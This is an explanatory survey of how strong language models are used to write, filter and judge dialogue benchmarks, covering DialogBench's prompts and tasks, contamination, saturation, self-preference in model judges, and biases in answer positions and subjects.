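# Using a Strong Language Model to Write Benchmarks for Dialogue Systems

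## What is a model-generated dialogue benchmark, and why build one?

A benchmark is a set of test questions with a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers use benchmarks to compare AI systems. A dialogue benchmark compares how well the systems converse, for example whether they keep track of what each speaker said five turns ago and whether their replies suit the mood. These systems are now nearly always large language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text to predict the next word. People used to write the test conversations or collect them from real life, but since about 2022, developers have increasingly let a strong language model write them.

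*DialogBench* (2023), by Ou, Lu and colleagues at the Chinese video company Kuaishou, is an early, large-scale example of a model-generated dialogue benchmark. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, wrote the dialogues, questions and correct answers for 12 tasks in English and Chinese, from detecting a speaker's emotion to picking a reply that fits a personality. Ou and colleagues then tested 26 models on it, and GPT-4 came first in both languages.

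### Two kinds of item

An item is a single unit of the test. A multiple-choice item consists of a short dialogue, a question about it, several options and an answer key, which is the option the benchmark counts as correct. In an invented example, Mara tells her brother Jonas that she has sold her car because her new office is a ten-minute walk from home. Later, Jonas asks whether she can drive him to the airport on Friday. The question is which reply fits: (A) "Sure, I'll fill the tank tonight." (B) "I'd have to borrow a car, but yes." (C) "I never learned to drive." (D) "Ask me once I've found a job." The answer key is B.

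An open-prompt item has no answer options and no answer key. The model being tested, called the candidate, receives a message such as "My sister's wedding is on Saturday and she hates being the centre of attention. Write me a short toast." After it replies, it receives a fixed follow-up: "Half that length, please, and no jokes." A second language model, the judge, then reads the exchange and grades it. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes the main ways of grading. The judge can compare two candidates' replies and choose the better one, or it can score a single reply, and the benchmark's builder can give it a reference answer. Comparison picks up finer differences, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of candidates. Scoring each reply separately avoids that growth, but the scores tend to shift when the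 judge model changes.

A few lines of code can score a multiple-choice test. Ou and colleagues chose that format because they wanted one measure for both tasks that call for understanding and tasks that call for writing a reply. But the format is less realistic. In *Benchmarking Foundation Models with Language-Model-as-an-Examiner*, Bai, Ying and colleagues (2023) object that people mostly talk to chatbots in free text. A candidate model that picks reply B from a list also might never have produced it unprompted.

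### The jobs in a benchmark

Besides serving as candidate or judge, a language model can take on three other roles. A generator writes the items, and a filter discards those that look faulty. A simulated user plays the human side of a live test conversation, which is necessary when the next message depends on the candidate's last reply. In *ToolTurns* (Gholami, King and Flanigan, 2026), for instance, the simulated user opens with a request that omits something the candidate needs, supplies the missing detail during the dialogue, and then makes two further requests that build on the conversation. Generators now also write tests for judges. *RankJudge* (2026) produces multi-turn dialogues from source documents and plants a chosen type of error in them, so the builder knows in advance what a competent judge should catch.

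The same model can do several of these jobs. In DialogBench, GPT-4 was generator, filter and candidate. *Enjoy Your Talk* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) requires the simulated user, candidate and judge to come from different model families, where a family is one developer's models in one series. Its main experiment breaks this rule, because Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro plays the user, judges the replies and is one of the 17 candidates. The DeepSeek model used as an alternative judge is also a candidate.

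### Why let a model write the test

Ou and colleagues grant that real human conversations would be the ideal material, but they worry that most of them, whether from social networks or public datasets, are probably already in the candidates' training data. Researchers call this contamination, and it means a candidate can repeat an answer instead of working it out. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) counts paraphrases, translations and discussions of test questions as contamination, along with exact copies. It lists several causes: benchmark files on code-sharing sites, blog posts that walk through solutions, fine-tuning data that imitates the test, and cheating.

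*NLP Evaluation in trouble* (2023) reports that ChatGPT, when asked, recited the opening lines of CoNLL-2003, a public dataset of labelled news text, including the labels and the headline "EU rejects German call to boycott British lamb". Conversations are especially likely to end up in training data because developers want them. *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training* (2025) describes deliberately adding years of public chat logs about the Ubuntu operating system to a training collection, in the expectation that human-to-human dialogue helps models that will serve as chatbots.

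Contamination raises some models' scores more than others because exposure differs a great deal between models. *Do Language Models Know Their Slang?* (2026) used a quiz in which a model must pick the original online post from a set that also includes versions with a few words changed. It estimated contamination at 57 to 62 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6, roughly 11 to 17 percent for two Llama models and zero for Qwen3-32B. These figures are preliminary and cover one kind of text, but gaps of that size could reorder a ranking.

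A language model can write new dialogues for a benchmark, and can write more if the old ones leak into training data. But it was trained on the same internet text as the models being tested, and may reproduce parts of it. Bai and colleagues compared 100 of their generated questions with the closest matches on the web and in a large public training collection. Word overlap, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged 0.293 for the web and 0.046 for the collection, which they take as a sign that most of the questions were new. This check would miss many paraphrases, because it only measures shared wording.

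Benchmarks also become less useful over time. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated when the leading models score close to the highest score reached so far and the differences between them could be noise. Its saturation index is exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores divided by the standard error of that gap. The index runs from 0 to 1, and 0.7 or more counts as high saturation. The standard error depends on the number of items, which the paper replaces with its square root so that huge tests do not dominate. On a test with 10,000 items, if the best model scores 90 percent, the index is about 0.8 when the fifth-best scores 88 percent and about 0.02 when it scores 80 percent.

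Of the 60 benchmarks studied, 29 were highly saturated by this measure. Age and a small number of items were the most consistent predictors of saturation, which seems to favour generation, since a model can write new items in large numbers. However, the link with size is partly built into the formula, which includes a standard error that shrinks as items are added. The fully synthetic benchmarks in the sample showed little saturation but were too new to judge. Benchmarks curated by experts were less saturated than others of similar age.

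Cost is another reason to have a model write the benchmark. According to *EternalMath* (2026), Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, drew on nearly 1,000 specialists and a prize pool of $500,000. The method in *LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory* (2025) produces an item for half a cent on average. In *Economic Evaluations of Language Models*, Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2026) estimate that their queries about work tasks cost less than $1,000 to produce, against more than $500,000 for GDPval, a comparable OpenAI benchmark with queries from human workers. They concede that GDPval has the better data. They first simply asked a model for queries, but the results were poor, and they had to add a simulated worker and a checking step.

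*SILENCER* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) adds two more reasons, which have become stronger as models have improved. Developers want tests for increasingly specialised uses, and human writers may struggle to write hard enough questions where models match or surpass people.

### Reading the numbers

Accuracy is the share of items on which the candidate's choice matches the answer key. The chance level is the accuracy expected from random guessing. With four options it is 25 percent, so a score of 40 percent is only 15 points above chance.

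Perplexity measures how improbable a text is according to a model. If the model gives the text's successive tokens (words or pieces of words) probabilities p₁ to p_N, the perplexity is exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ), so a model that gives every token a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10. DialogBench uses perplexity to score pre-trained models, which have only learned to continue text and may not follow an instruction to answer with a letter. It appends each option to the dialogue and question and counts the one with the lowest perplexity as the model's answer. Instruction-tuned models, which have been further trained to follow requests, are given all the options at once and reply with a label. Because the two methods differ, scores are easier to compare within each group than between them.

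To compare two benchmarks, researchers compute a correlation, which is 1 for perfect agreement, around 0 for no agreement and −1 for complete reversal. Pearson's correlation measures how closely the two sets of scores follow a straight line. Spearman's does the same with ranks instead of scores. Kendall's is the share of model pairs that the two benchmarks order the same way minus the share they order differently.

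The generated benchmarks in *LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory* reach an average Pearson correlation of 0.953 and a Spearman correlation of 0.966 with human-made ones. Wan and colleagues report a lower Spearman figure, 0.67 on average, between their synthetic tests and tests from real user queries on the same 20 work activities. Even two highly correlated benchmarks can disagree about which model is best, the error that matters most to a leaderboard. If they rank seven models identically except for swapping the top two, Spearman's correlation is still 0.96 and Kendall's 0.90.

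### Origins

*Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez et al., 2022) showed that the approach could work at scale. Language models wrote 154 test sets about language model behaviour, such as a tendency to repeat a user's opinions back, and human raters agreed with 90 to 100 percent of the labels. In March 2023, LMSYS applied the approach to chatbots in *Vicuna*, a blog post announcing its open chatbot. GPT-4 wrote questions in eight categories, the team kept ten from each, and GPT-4 then graded the answers of five chatbots. Vicuna's total score was 92 percent of ChatGPT's, though the post called the exercise "fun and non-scientific".

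Several of the same people followed it in June with MT-Bench (Zheng and colleagues). This time people wrote the 80 questions, each with a follow-up, and GPT-4 only judged the answers. Its judgments agreed with human preferences more than 80 percent of the time, about as often as humans agreed with each other. GPT-4 gave its own replies a win rate 10 percent higher than human voters did, and Claude-v1 gave its own a win rate 25 percent higher, while GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. Zheng and colleagues said they had too little data to tell whether these differences were due to bias.

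In the same month, Bai and colleagues argued instead that the same model should write the questions and judge the answers. In a pilot, GPT-4 had misjudged 18 of 100 answers to questions from an existing dataset, which they attributed to gaps in its knowledge. They therefore had the judge ask only questions it could answer itself. GPT-4 wrote 10,000 questions across 1,000 subject areas, and human experts found no mistakes in its own answers to 100 of them. Such an examiner may well be competent without being impartial, and they cite the proverb "A man who is his own lawyer has a fool for his client" for the case where it has to grade itself.

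They therefore also tried peer examination, in which models examine one another. Claude, ChatGPT, Bard and Vicuna each set 100 questions and graded the other three, and a vote combined the results. The final order matched a leaderboard based on human votes. But barring self-grading distorted the scores in another way, because Claude was by far the strictest examiner and the only model it didn't grade was itself. It gave full marks to 41 or 42 percent of its rivals' answers, while the other three examiners gave full marks to 92 to 100 percent. Claude's raw average was 98.0, against 77 to 80 for the rest. After Bai and colleagues rescaled each examiner's marks, all four models scored between 97.8 and 99.7.

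### The generator as candidate

A model used to build or judge a benchmark can bias the results toward related models, even if it is not being tested itself. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ties: the same model may do two jobs, one model may descend from another through further training or through training on its outputs, or both may belong to one family. The paper considers a model that writes training data and a model that judges, but the same ties can link any two jobs in a benchmark. Descent, or lineage, is the hardest to trace because it crosses company lines and most developers do not disclose their training data. Vicuna's lineage is unusually open. It is Meta's LLaMA after further training on about 70,000 conversations that users had with ChatGPT, so it descends from both.

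| Benchmark | Writes the items or user turns | Decides the score | Candidates with a tie to those models |
|---|---|---|---|
| DialogBench (Ou and colleagues) | GPT-4 | GPT-4's answer key | GPT-4 itself, ChatGPT |
| Vicuna test (LMSYS) | GPT-4 | GPT-4 | ChatGPT, Vicuna |
| MT-Bench (Zheng and colleagues) | People | GPT-4 | GPT-4 itself, GPT-3.5 |
| Examiner test (Bai and colleagues) | GPT-4 | GPT-4 | ChatGPT, Vicuna |
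| EYT-Bench (Gong and colleagues) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro itself, Gemini 3 Flash |

The overlap persists with newer models. In *K-Bench* (2026), a test of scientific agents, two of the three judges are also among the models tested and grade their own runs.

GPT-4 scored 86.06 percent on the English version of DialogBench, and ChatGPT came second with 78.08 percent. On the Chinese version, they scored 81.54 and 70.42 percent. GPT-4 may have been the best of the 26 models at dialogue. It may also have gained from having written the questions, supplied the answer key, and kept only the items it judged correct. Yuan and colleagues call this kind of inflation self-bias; the counterpart in a model acting as a judge is self-preference. Both explanations would put GPT-4 first, so we can't tell from the ranking how much each contributed. Separating them would require a second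 test of the same models that GPT-4 had no part in making, which DialogBench lacks.

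## How does a strong model write a dialogue test item?

A builder can fix some parts of a generated item in advance, such as its subject, but can only request others, and the output may not match the request. The generator fills in whatever the prompt leaves out with the situations and wording that its training made most probable. DialogBench relies mostly on requests. Many later methods fix more of the item before generation.

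### DialogBench's tasks and question format

Ou and colleagues started from four qualities that researchers often use to judge open-ended chatbots: coherence, consistency, diversity and fluency. Language models had already become good at diversity and fluency, so the team replaced those with correctness and safety, then looked for established dialogue tasks under each heading. They write that they paid more attention to tasks GPT-4 does well, which is why safety has only one task, spotting offensive remarks. The test therefore probably under-represents tasks GPT-4 was bad at.

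| Task | What the candidate chooses | Options | Items | Average turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slot filling | The value of a detail, such as a date or place | 4 | 879 | 7.49 |
| Intent classification | What a speaker plans or wants to do | 4 | 931 | 7.72 |
| Knowledge-grounded response | The reply that uses a background text correctly | 4 | 784 | 7.41 |
| Commonsense-aware response | The reply whose everyday knowledge is right | 4 | 709 | 7.14 |
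| Dialogue infilling | The missing line before a known reply | 4 | 776 | 7.68 |
| Multi-turn response | The most coherent next reply | 4 | 800 | 7.66 |
| Personality-grounded response | The reply that fits a described personality | 4 | 832 | 7.16 |
| Relation classification | How the speakers are related | 4 | 855 | 8.56 |
| Emotion detection | How a speaker feels about an event | 4 | 823 | 7.09 |
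| Dialogue inference | Whether a line implies a statement, contradicts it or does neither | 3 | 882 | 6.39 |
| Dialogue summarization | The best summary | 4 | 738 | 9.11 |
| Offensive detection | Whether the dialogue contains an offensive remark | 2 | 802 | 8.25 |

The total is 9,811 items, which the paper does not split between English and Chinese. One turn is a message from each speaker.

Half of these tasks originally required a system to write a reply, a missing line or a summary. To turn them into multiple choice, GPT-4 has to write several complete texts, all but one of them wrong for a particular reason. For personality-grounded responses, all four replies should make sense and differ only in how well they fit the personality. For commonsense-aware responses, each reply should contain a commonsense claim, and only one of the claims should be true. For dialogue infilling, GPT-4 writes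 four possible lines, picks one at random and then writes a reply that fits it.

The number of options affects how to read the scores. DialogBench's overall score is the plain average of the 12 tasks, so a candidate that guessed every time would get about 27.8 percent overall, and about 50 percent on offensive detection. The pre-trained models averaged 53.44 percent on offensive detection in Chinese, barely above guessing, and 40.33 percent in English. Ou and colleagues credit these models with some ability on the task because of the Chinese score.

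### The prompt

Each task has its own prompt. Ou and colleagues built it from four ingredients, which they took from a survey of language models. In the slot-filling prompt, they look like this:

- The goal description casts GPT-4 as an expert question setter and lists the steps. It should choose a slot (a type of detail, such as a time or place), write a dialogue of more than ten turns in which the slot comes up several times, and then write a question about it.
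- The input data, despite its name, consists mainly of rules that make the question hard, modelled on human qualification exams. All the options should come from the dialogue and resemble one another in length and content, and answering should take an understanding of the whole conversation.
- The contextual information defines the terms "multi-turn dialogue" and "slot filling".
- The prompt style sets the order of writing: dialogue, question, options, analysis, answer. This is a form of chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before its conclusion. A language model produces text from left to right, so the answer letter can depend on the analysis only if the analysis comes first.

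The prompt also follows three design principles: state the goal clearly, break it into small steps, and use a format the model handles well. The format is JSON, a labelled text format that a program can read. The prompt opens by telling GPT-4 that the test is for human data annotators, and it does not mention language models.

Ou and colleagues gave GPT-4 no sample items to imitate, unlike many other projects that used it to generate data. Samples would probably have made the new items resemble them in subject and phrasing, but without samples GPT-4 could rely only on the prompt and what it had learned about exam questions.

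Every prompt has a placeholder for the subject area, which the builders fill from a list of 20 so that GPT-4 doesn't keep using the same subjects. The prompts for relation classification, inference and offensive remarks have a second placeholder, which holds the answer. If the builders enter "neighbours" for relation classification, GPT-4 writes a dialogue between neighbours. In the other nine tasks, GPT-4 produces the right answer itself.

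The sampling settings control how random the writing is. The software divides the model's score for each possible next token by a number called the temperature, then converts the results into probabilities. A low temperature favours the most likely tokens, and the temperature of 1 used here leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. The presence penalty, set to 0.6, lowers the score of any token that has already appeared, which cuts its odds against an unused token by a factor of about 1.8 (e to the power of 0.6). The penalty discourages repetition within one response, but it can't prevent two separate items from having much the same story.

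The version of GPT-4 that wrote the items, gpt-4-0314, is also the version that later took the test.

### One item from prompt to question

In this invented example of a slot-filling item, the builder enters "household chores" as the subject. GPT-4 chooses the day of a boiler repair as the slot. It also gives the speakers personalities, which the prompt requires so that some conversations are unfriendly. Here, the first speaker is short-tempered and the second is patient.

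GPT-4 then writes the dialogue. The first speaker complains that the engineer should have come on Tuesday. The second explains that the company has moved the visit to Thursday, and the first objects that they will be at the hospital with their mother all that day. Several messages later, the second speaker mentions phoning the company again and getting the visit moved to the day after the hospital trip. The plasterer, who had planned to come on Friday, will come on Monday instead.

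GPT-4 then writes the question, "On which day will the engineer repair the boiler?", and four options, Monday, Tuesday, Thursday and Friday. Next it writes an analysis, which states that the hospital trip is on Thursday and the repair is on the following day, so the answer is Friday. It finishes with the letter for that option. The builders then shuffle the options, because some candidates favour certain positions. Finally, GPT-4 is given a second prompt to check the item and discard it if it seems faulty.

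An instruction-tuned candidate receives the dialogue formatted as its own chat history. The first speaker's lines appear as the user's messages and the second speaker's as the candidate's earlier replies. The question and its options form the user's next message.

In this invented item, GPT-4 follows every instruction in the prompt. The slot-filling example that Ou and colleagues print is easier. Two people discuss their holidays, and one says they plan to leave for Hawaii on July 15th. The question asks when that speaker left, and the options are July 15th, mid-September, early August and late June. The dialogue never mentions mid-September or early August, although the prompt requires all options to come from the dialogue. One line gives the answer, although the question should require the whole conversation. The speakers also ask each other several questions, which the prompt tells GPT-4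 to avoid.

The printed dialogue has nine turns, although the prompt asks for more than ten. All 12 prompts ask for dialogues of at least ten turns, but the average falls below ten in every task. GPT-4 may well comply even less with vaguer requests, such as making the question "as difficult as possible", and that is harder to check than a dialogue's length.

### Drawing the details at random

One remedy is to let the generator make fewer decisions. Yu, Zhuang and colleagues (2023) describe a version called AttrPrompt in *Large Language Model as Attributed Training Data Generator*. They used it to write training texts for classifiers, but test builders have since adopted it.

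A simple prompt to ChatGPT for a *New York Times* article specifies only a topic, such as the federal budget. AttrPrompt adds a subtopic, a length, a writing style and a location. Yu and colleagues chose these attributes by asking ChatGPT which features of a news article matter and keeping the best suggestions. They chose the possible values of each attribute the same way, and removed any that could belong to two topics, such as a subtopic of "economy" that would suit "international business" equally well. For each article, a program picks one value per attribute at random, for example defence spending, 30 to 80 words, investigative journalism and North America. The news attributes allow 600 combinations per topic.

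The simple prompt doesn't specify a location, and a trained classifier estimated that 68.01 percent of the resulting articles were about North America and 0.69 percent about Africa. AttrPrompt instead draws the location at random from six regions. It has less effect on word choice. Its articles used a larger vocabulary than those from the simple prompt, but a much smaller one than real articles. A builder who uses this method controls every attribute on the list, but everything else, including the plot and the phrasing, still depends on the generator's defaults.

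*Zero-shot Benchmarking* (Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) uses the same idea to produce open prompts. The builder writes only a template for generating items and a set of instructions for the judge. The template for chat prompts has placeholders for topic, subtopic, difficulty, style, length, and the supposed writer's background and writing skill, which allow 9,832,320 combinations. The template also includes an instruction to write a reference answer, which the judge can use. For each task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 500 items and then graded every candidate's reply on a six-point scale.

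The English benchmark ordered 85.7 percent of model pairs the same way as Chatbot Arena, a website where people chat with two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Adding attributes to the template raised this kind of agreement by more than 6 percentage points in some set-ups, while going from 100 items to 500 added only about 2.5 points. This suggests that builders should make the items more varied before making more of them.

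Random draws leave gaps, however. Five hundred items cover a tiny part of the nearly ten million possible combinations, and no chat prompt had artificial intelligence or remote work as its subtopic. A bigger limitation for dialogue is that each item is a single opening message, so the candidate never has to handle a second turn.

### Can a builder order a difficult item?

Pombal and colleagues specify difficulty in the prompt, as they do other attributes. *LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory* gives reason to doubt that this works. It asked GPT-4o mini to write general-knowledge questions at difficulty levels from 1 to 10. The paper measures each question's actual difficulty by how often a panel of models got it wrong. The Spearman correlation between requested and actual difficulty was 0.021, almost zero. When GPT-4o mini instead rated the difficulty of finished questions, the correlation was still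 only 0.089.

The paper's own method, BenchMaker, has the generator answer each of its own questions several times and uses the share of answers that differ from the key as the difficulty label. If three attempts in ten disagree with the key, the label is 0.3. This raised the correlation to 0.415. A question with a wrong answer key would also look difficult, so the label's accuracy depends on the earlier checks. The label also reflects what is hard for the generator, which may not be hard for other models.

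BenchMaker needs only a written description of what the test should measure. From there, *LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory* combines several techniques:

1. Random attributes vary the questions, as in AttrPrompt.
2. The generator writes five versions of each item, and a program keeps the one whose vocabulary differs most from that of the earlier items in the prompt.
3. While writing, the generator checks the question, the reasoning, the options and the answer in turn, and starts again if it finds an error.
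4. It then answers the finished question several times. If its most common answer contradicts the key, it compares the two lines of reasoning and chooses one.
5. The hardest items so far go back into the prompt as examples, with a request for something harder. The generator also receives strategies for raising difficulty, which it wrote itself beforehand.

These aims conflict to some extent. On mathematics questions, a judge model rated how often items were clear and correctly answered, on a scale where the human-made test scores 1. Plain prompting scored 0.665. Steps 1 and 2 made the questions more varied but lowered the score to 0.623. The two checking steps raised it to 1.019, and the push for difficulty lowered it to 0.930. In return, the panel's error rate on the hardest fifth of the items rose from 0.515 to 0.768. The Pearson correlation between scores on the generated mathematics test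 and the human-made one was also higher, at 0.935 compared with 0.687 for plain prompting.

A manual check of 80 BenchMaker items found six faulty ones, three with a wrong answer key and three with no correct option. All these tests concerned mathematics, general knowledge and everyday reasoning, so it is unclear how well the method would work for dialogue. Gholami and colleagues apply a related idea to conversation in ToolTurns. A checker looks for defects in the simulated user's messages, and a fixer rewrites them. In a blind comparison, people preferred the rewritten messages.

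More recent work supports measuring an item's difficulty rather than asking the generator for a particular level. *MS-Exam-Gen* (2026) generates questions about brain scans in multiple sclerosis. Items that combine several sources should have been the hardest, but in the first version they were the easiest group. After the questions were regenerated to remove accidental clues, accuracy on these items fell by 6.4 percentage points. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) starts from gaps in an existing test's range of difficulty. A model rewrites items near a gap, a panel of models attempts each new version several times, and a statistical model uses the results to estimate its difficulty. The process repeats for a set number of rounds. Using a panel makes the measurement less dependent on the generator, but the builder has to pay for all those attempts.

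### Selecting real prompts instead

A builder can also have a model choose test items from real users' messages instead of writing them. Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, built Arena-Hard this way from 200,000 Chatbot Arena prompts. They removed duplicates, non-English text and conversations of more than one turn, and used software to group the remaining prompts into about 4,000 topics. GPT-4 Turbo gave each prompt one point for each of seven qualities it showed, including specificity, complexity, creativity and technical accuracy. They dropped prompts with fewer than six points and topics that averaged fewer than five, and drew two prompts from each of 250 remaining topics.

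Prompt selection makes a large difference. Li and colleagues repeated the process on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. The resulting benchmark had a Spearman correlation of 0.915 with human preferences, compared with 0.455 for 250 WildChat prompts chosen at random.

In this approach, real people supply the wording and the builder controls the source and the selection criteria, so the model's habits affect only how it applies those criteria. But the criteria favour technical problems. Topics such as game development and mathematical proofs scored high, while "Flirty Texting Strategies" scored low. That may suit a test of problem-solving, but it removes much of the casual talk that a dialogue benchmark needs. The first step had already removed every longer conversation.

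Selecting Arena-Hard's prompts cost about $500, while Pombal and colleagues generated their English set for about $5. With their judging method, the Arena-Hard prompts matched the Arena's order for 90.5 percent of pairs of models in English, compared with 85.7 percent for the generated prompts. They regard the Arena-Hard figure as an upper bound, because those prompts and the reference ranking come from the same website. In French, the generated prompts did slightly better than a translation of Arena-Hard, at 84.9 percent compared with 83.3 percent.

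Two benchmarks from 2026 use longer conversations involving real people. *Evaluating LLM-Simulated Conversations in Modeling Inconsistent and Uncollaborative Behaviors* (2026) takes 300 human conversations from six existing datasets for its test set. The candidate continues each conversation after 30 turns, and the next 30 human turns serve as the reference. OpenAI's o4-mini only extracts background information and summarises what came before. If those datasets are public, the contamination that worried Ou and colleagues is a risk again. *AttuneBench* (2026) instead has participants hold new conversations with a range of models and label every turn themselves. It then tests how closely a candidate's reading of the participant's emotions matches those labels. This gives the builder a human answer key, but requires recruiting people for every new conversation.

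### Deciding the answer before the dialogue

Several dialogue benchmarks from 2026 still use a generator but reverse DialogBench's order of work. The most detailed example is *SocialMemBench* (Owolabi, 2026), which tests whether an AI system's memory can keep track of who said what in group chats. Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes its material in three stages.

Claude first creates a group of 4 to 30 people, with their preferences, relationships and ways of speaking. Each group must have at least one rule that somebody disputes, and each person must have changed their mind about something. Next, Claude writes the group's chats and plants two to four facts in each. The facts mostly come out indirectly, through behaviour, a complaint or an evasive answer. For every fact, the pipeline records whom it concerns, who revealed it and the exact words they used. Claude then writes questions about the planted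 facts. One question is whether a neighbourhood group's rule of raising problems in the chat before contacting the council applies to everyone.

SocialMemBench contains 1,031 questions about 43 groups, and each answer points to a specific line. Owolabi argues that real chat logs could not provide this, because nobody has annotated them in such detail. The benchmark's builder controls the group's structure, the kinds of facts and where the evidence sits, while Claude decides how a person hints at something or dodges a question. In DialogBench's slot-filling prompt, by contrast, GPT-4 chooses only the type of detail before writing the dialogue and picks the answer afterward.

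Other papers use similar designs. *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026), a Chinese benchmark with conversations of 12 to 76 turns, fixes the answers and marking criteria before adding irrelevant topics as distractions. *Beyond Dyadic Memory* (2026) plans the events of its group conversations in advance and has people review the plans and questions. The paper explains that automatic generation alone has trouble linking scattered evidence to one unambiguous answer. *EngramaBench* (2026) controls the mix of questions with quotas. Each of its five fictional people has 20 conversations and 30 questions, eight adversarial. *BenchBench* (2026), which compares models as test designers, uses both quotas and a standard description of each subject.

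*Reasoning Gets Harder for LLMs Inside A Dialogue* (2026) gives the model the smallest role. People write a template for each conversation, and a program fills in the details from a database, so a program can verify every item's answer. The model only paraphrases the template. People check that the meaning hasn't changed, and a program checks that all the placeholders are still there. This method limits variety, because every conversation for a task follows the same basic course.

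When a model invents the story, benchmark builders now try to counter its habits through the prompt. *PRAGMA* (2026), which generates fictional users whose preferences change over time, prompts the model to include plateaus and partial reversals and to "avoid overly clean or perfectly structured progression". The model may not follow these instructions, as with DialogBench's request for ten turns, and checking whether it did is much harder than counting turns.

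## Which biases appear in the generated dialogues, and how are they corrected?

Ou and colleagues found three biases in the dialogues GPT-4 wrote from their basic prompt. The model spread the correct answers unevenly over the options, overused a few common subjects, and produced almost no unfriendly speakers. The researchers could shuffle the options and choose the subjects themselves, but they could correct the tone only by adding a request to the prompt.

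### The position of the correct answer

An uneven answer key distorts scores if the models being tested also favour certain answer positions. Ou and colleagues checked this by putting every correct answer in the same position, then repeating the test with other positions. Several models' accuracy changed with the position.

Suppose a candidate can answer 60 percent of the items and picks A for the rest. If A is correct for a quarter of the items, the candidate scores 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.25 = 70 percent. If A is correct for 40 percent of them, it scores 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.40 = 76 percent. If D is then correct for only 10 percent, a second candidate that can answer just as many items but picks D for the rest scores 64 percent. The 12-point gap between the two comes from the uneven placement of correct answers, not from a difference in conversational ability.

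Newer generators show the same bias. In *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?*, Tang, Duan and Cai (2026) had ten language models write four-option questions about school subjects and news articles. Llama models tended to put the correct answer at A, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models at B, and Gemini models at B or C. Almost all the models put it at D too rarely. By the paper's bias measure, about a third of Gemini 3 Pro's correct answers on school subjects would have to move for each position to have an equal share, compared with about 12 percent for Mistral 7B.

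*Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that some candidates also avoid D, so they would score higher on an unshuffled test. A generator would gain on its own test too if it favours the same letter when writing and answering questions.

Asking the generator for balance only partly corrects the bias. When Tang and colleagues did this, the bias nearly disappeared for DeepSeek-Reasoner and Gemini 3 Pro on the news questions, but smaller models still had difficulty. This approach also depends on the model writing many questions at once, so that it can keep count.

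The correct answer's position seems to be partly determined before the model writes any options. Tang and colleagues trained a small classifier on the model's internal activations at the end of the question, and it predicted the position better than chance. Altering those activations in a Llama model moved up to 22 percent of the answers from A to B, but it sometimes changed the question too, for example from one about the world's largest desert to one about the largest continent. Shuffling the finished options, as Ou and colleagues do, is simpler and doesn't change the question.

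With 800 shuffled items, the share with the correct answer at A will usually fall within 3 points of 25 percent. A 3-point difference would change the score of the example candidate that picks A when unsure by only 1.2 points. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* offers some confirmation. Its answer key was already roughly balanced, and scores from a single run were very close to the average of four runs with the correct answer at A, B, C and D in turn.

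Shuffling doesn't remove the candidate's own bias. A model that strongly favours B can still miss an answer at D that it would have recognised at B. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) moved every correct answer in MMLU, a large knowledge test, to each of the four positions. When models answered English questions directly, without examples, the gap between their best and worst positions was 15.3 points for the small Qwen3-1.7B and 3.6 points for GPT-5.2. On Chinese questions, GPT-5.2's gap was 20.8 points even when it was prompted to think step by step, while DeepSeek-V4's was 2.2. Models that reason at length before answering showed almost no position bias.

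In DialogBench, this problem mainly affects the instruction-tuned candidates, most of which were small models that had to reply with only a letter. Their scores may understate their abilities. The problem does not affect the pre-trained candidates, because perplexity scoring evaluates each option separately.

### The subject of the conversation

To find the second bias, Ou and colleagues asked GPT-4 to name the subject area, or domain, of each dialogue it had written. A few domains made up much of the set, and many others appeared only rarely. The common domains would therefore dominate the overall score, and the rare ones would have too few items for a reliable separate score.

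To correct the bias, they filled the placeholder in the prompt from a list of 20 domains. Ten come from daily life: cooking, travel, household chores, film, neighbourhood, workplace, music, shopping, games and sports. The other ten are fields of knowledge: history, philosophy, sociology, psychology, economics, geography, physics, biology, computer science and medicine.

This gives each domain enough items, but it doesn't make the mix realistic. Ou and colleagues chose the domains by observing what human dialogues are about, not by counting how often each topic comes up in a sample of real conversations. People surely talk about household chores more often than philosophy, yet the goal was an equal number of items for each domain. The evidence for the original imbalance also comes from GPT-4's own labels, and the paper reports no human check of them.

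The choice of domains affects the scores. On the Chinese version, the instruction-tuned models averaged 52.14 percent on daily life and 56.07 percent on fields of knowledge. GPT-4 ranged from 74.60 percent on household chores to 88.53 percent on medicine. Ou and colleagues suspect that training models as assistants favours professional knowledge over everyday life. The daily-life items could also be harder or less clear, which is difficult to tell without human scores for each domain. But the 13 instruction-tuned models rank in the same order on both groups of domains, so a more realistic balance between the two would probably change the scores much more than the ranking.

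Later generated datasets also have odd mixes of subjects. In *SpeechDialogueFactory* (2025), 20.5 percent of the generated spoken dialogues are about lifestyle and social media and 9.8 percent are about history and archaeology, but only 4.6 percent are about family and personal relationships.

Fixing a dialogue's subject also leaves open who the speakers are. Bian, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion*, had eight language models invent people for chatroom conversations. Professionals, such as software engineers and teachers, made up 27 to 62 percent of the invented people, depending on the model, compared with 10.4 percent of the world's workforce. Farming, fishing and elementary occupations account for 40.2 percent of real workers but at most 6.4 percent of any model's invented people. Books may be partly responsible, because 52.2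 percent of the mentions of occupations in Google's collection of digitised books refer to professionals.

*The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) found that GPT-4o's conversations on the same topic had a highly uniform pattern of dialogue acts (what speakers do with their words, such as asking or agreeing).

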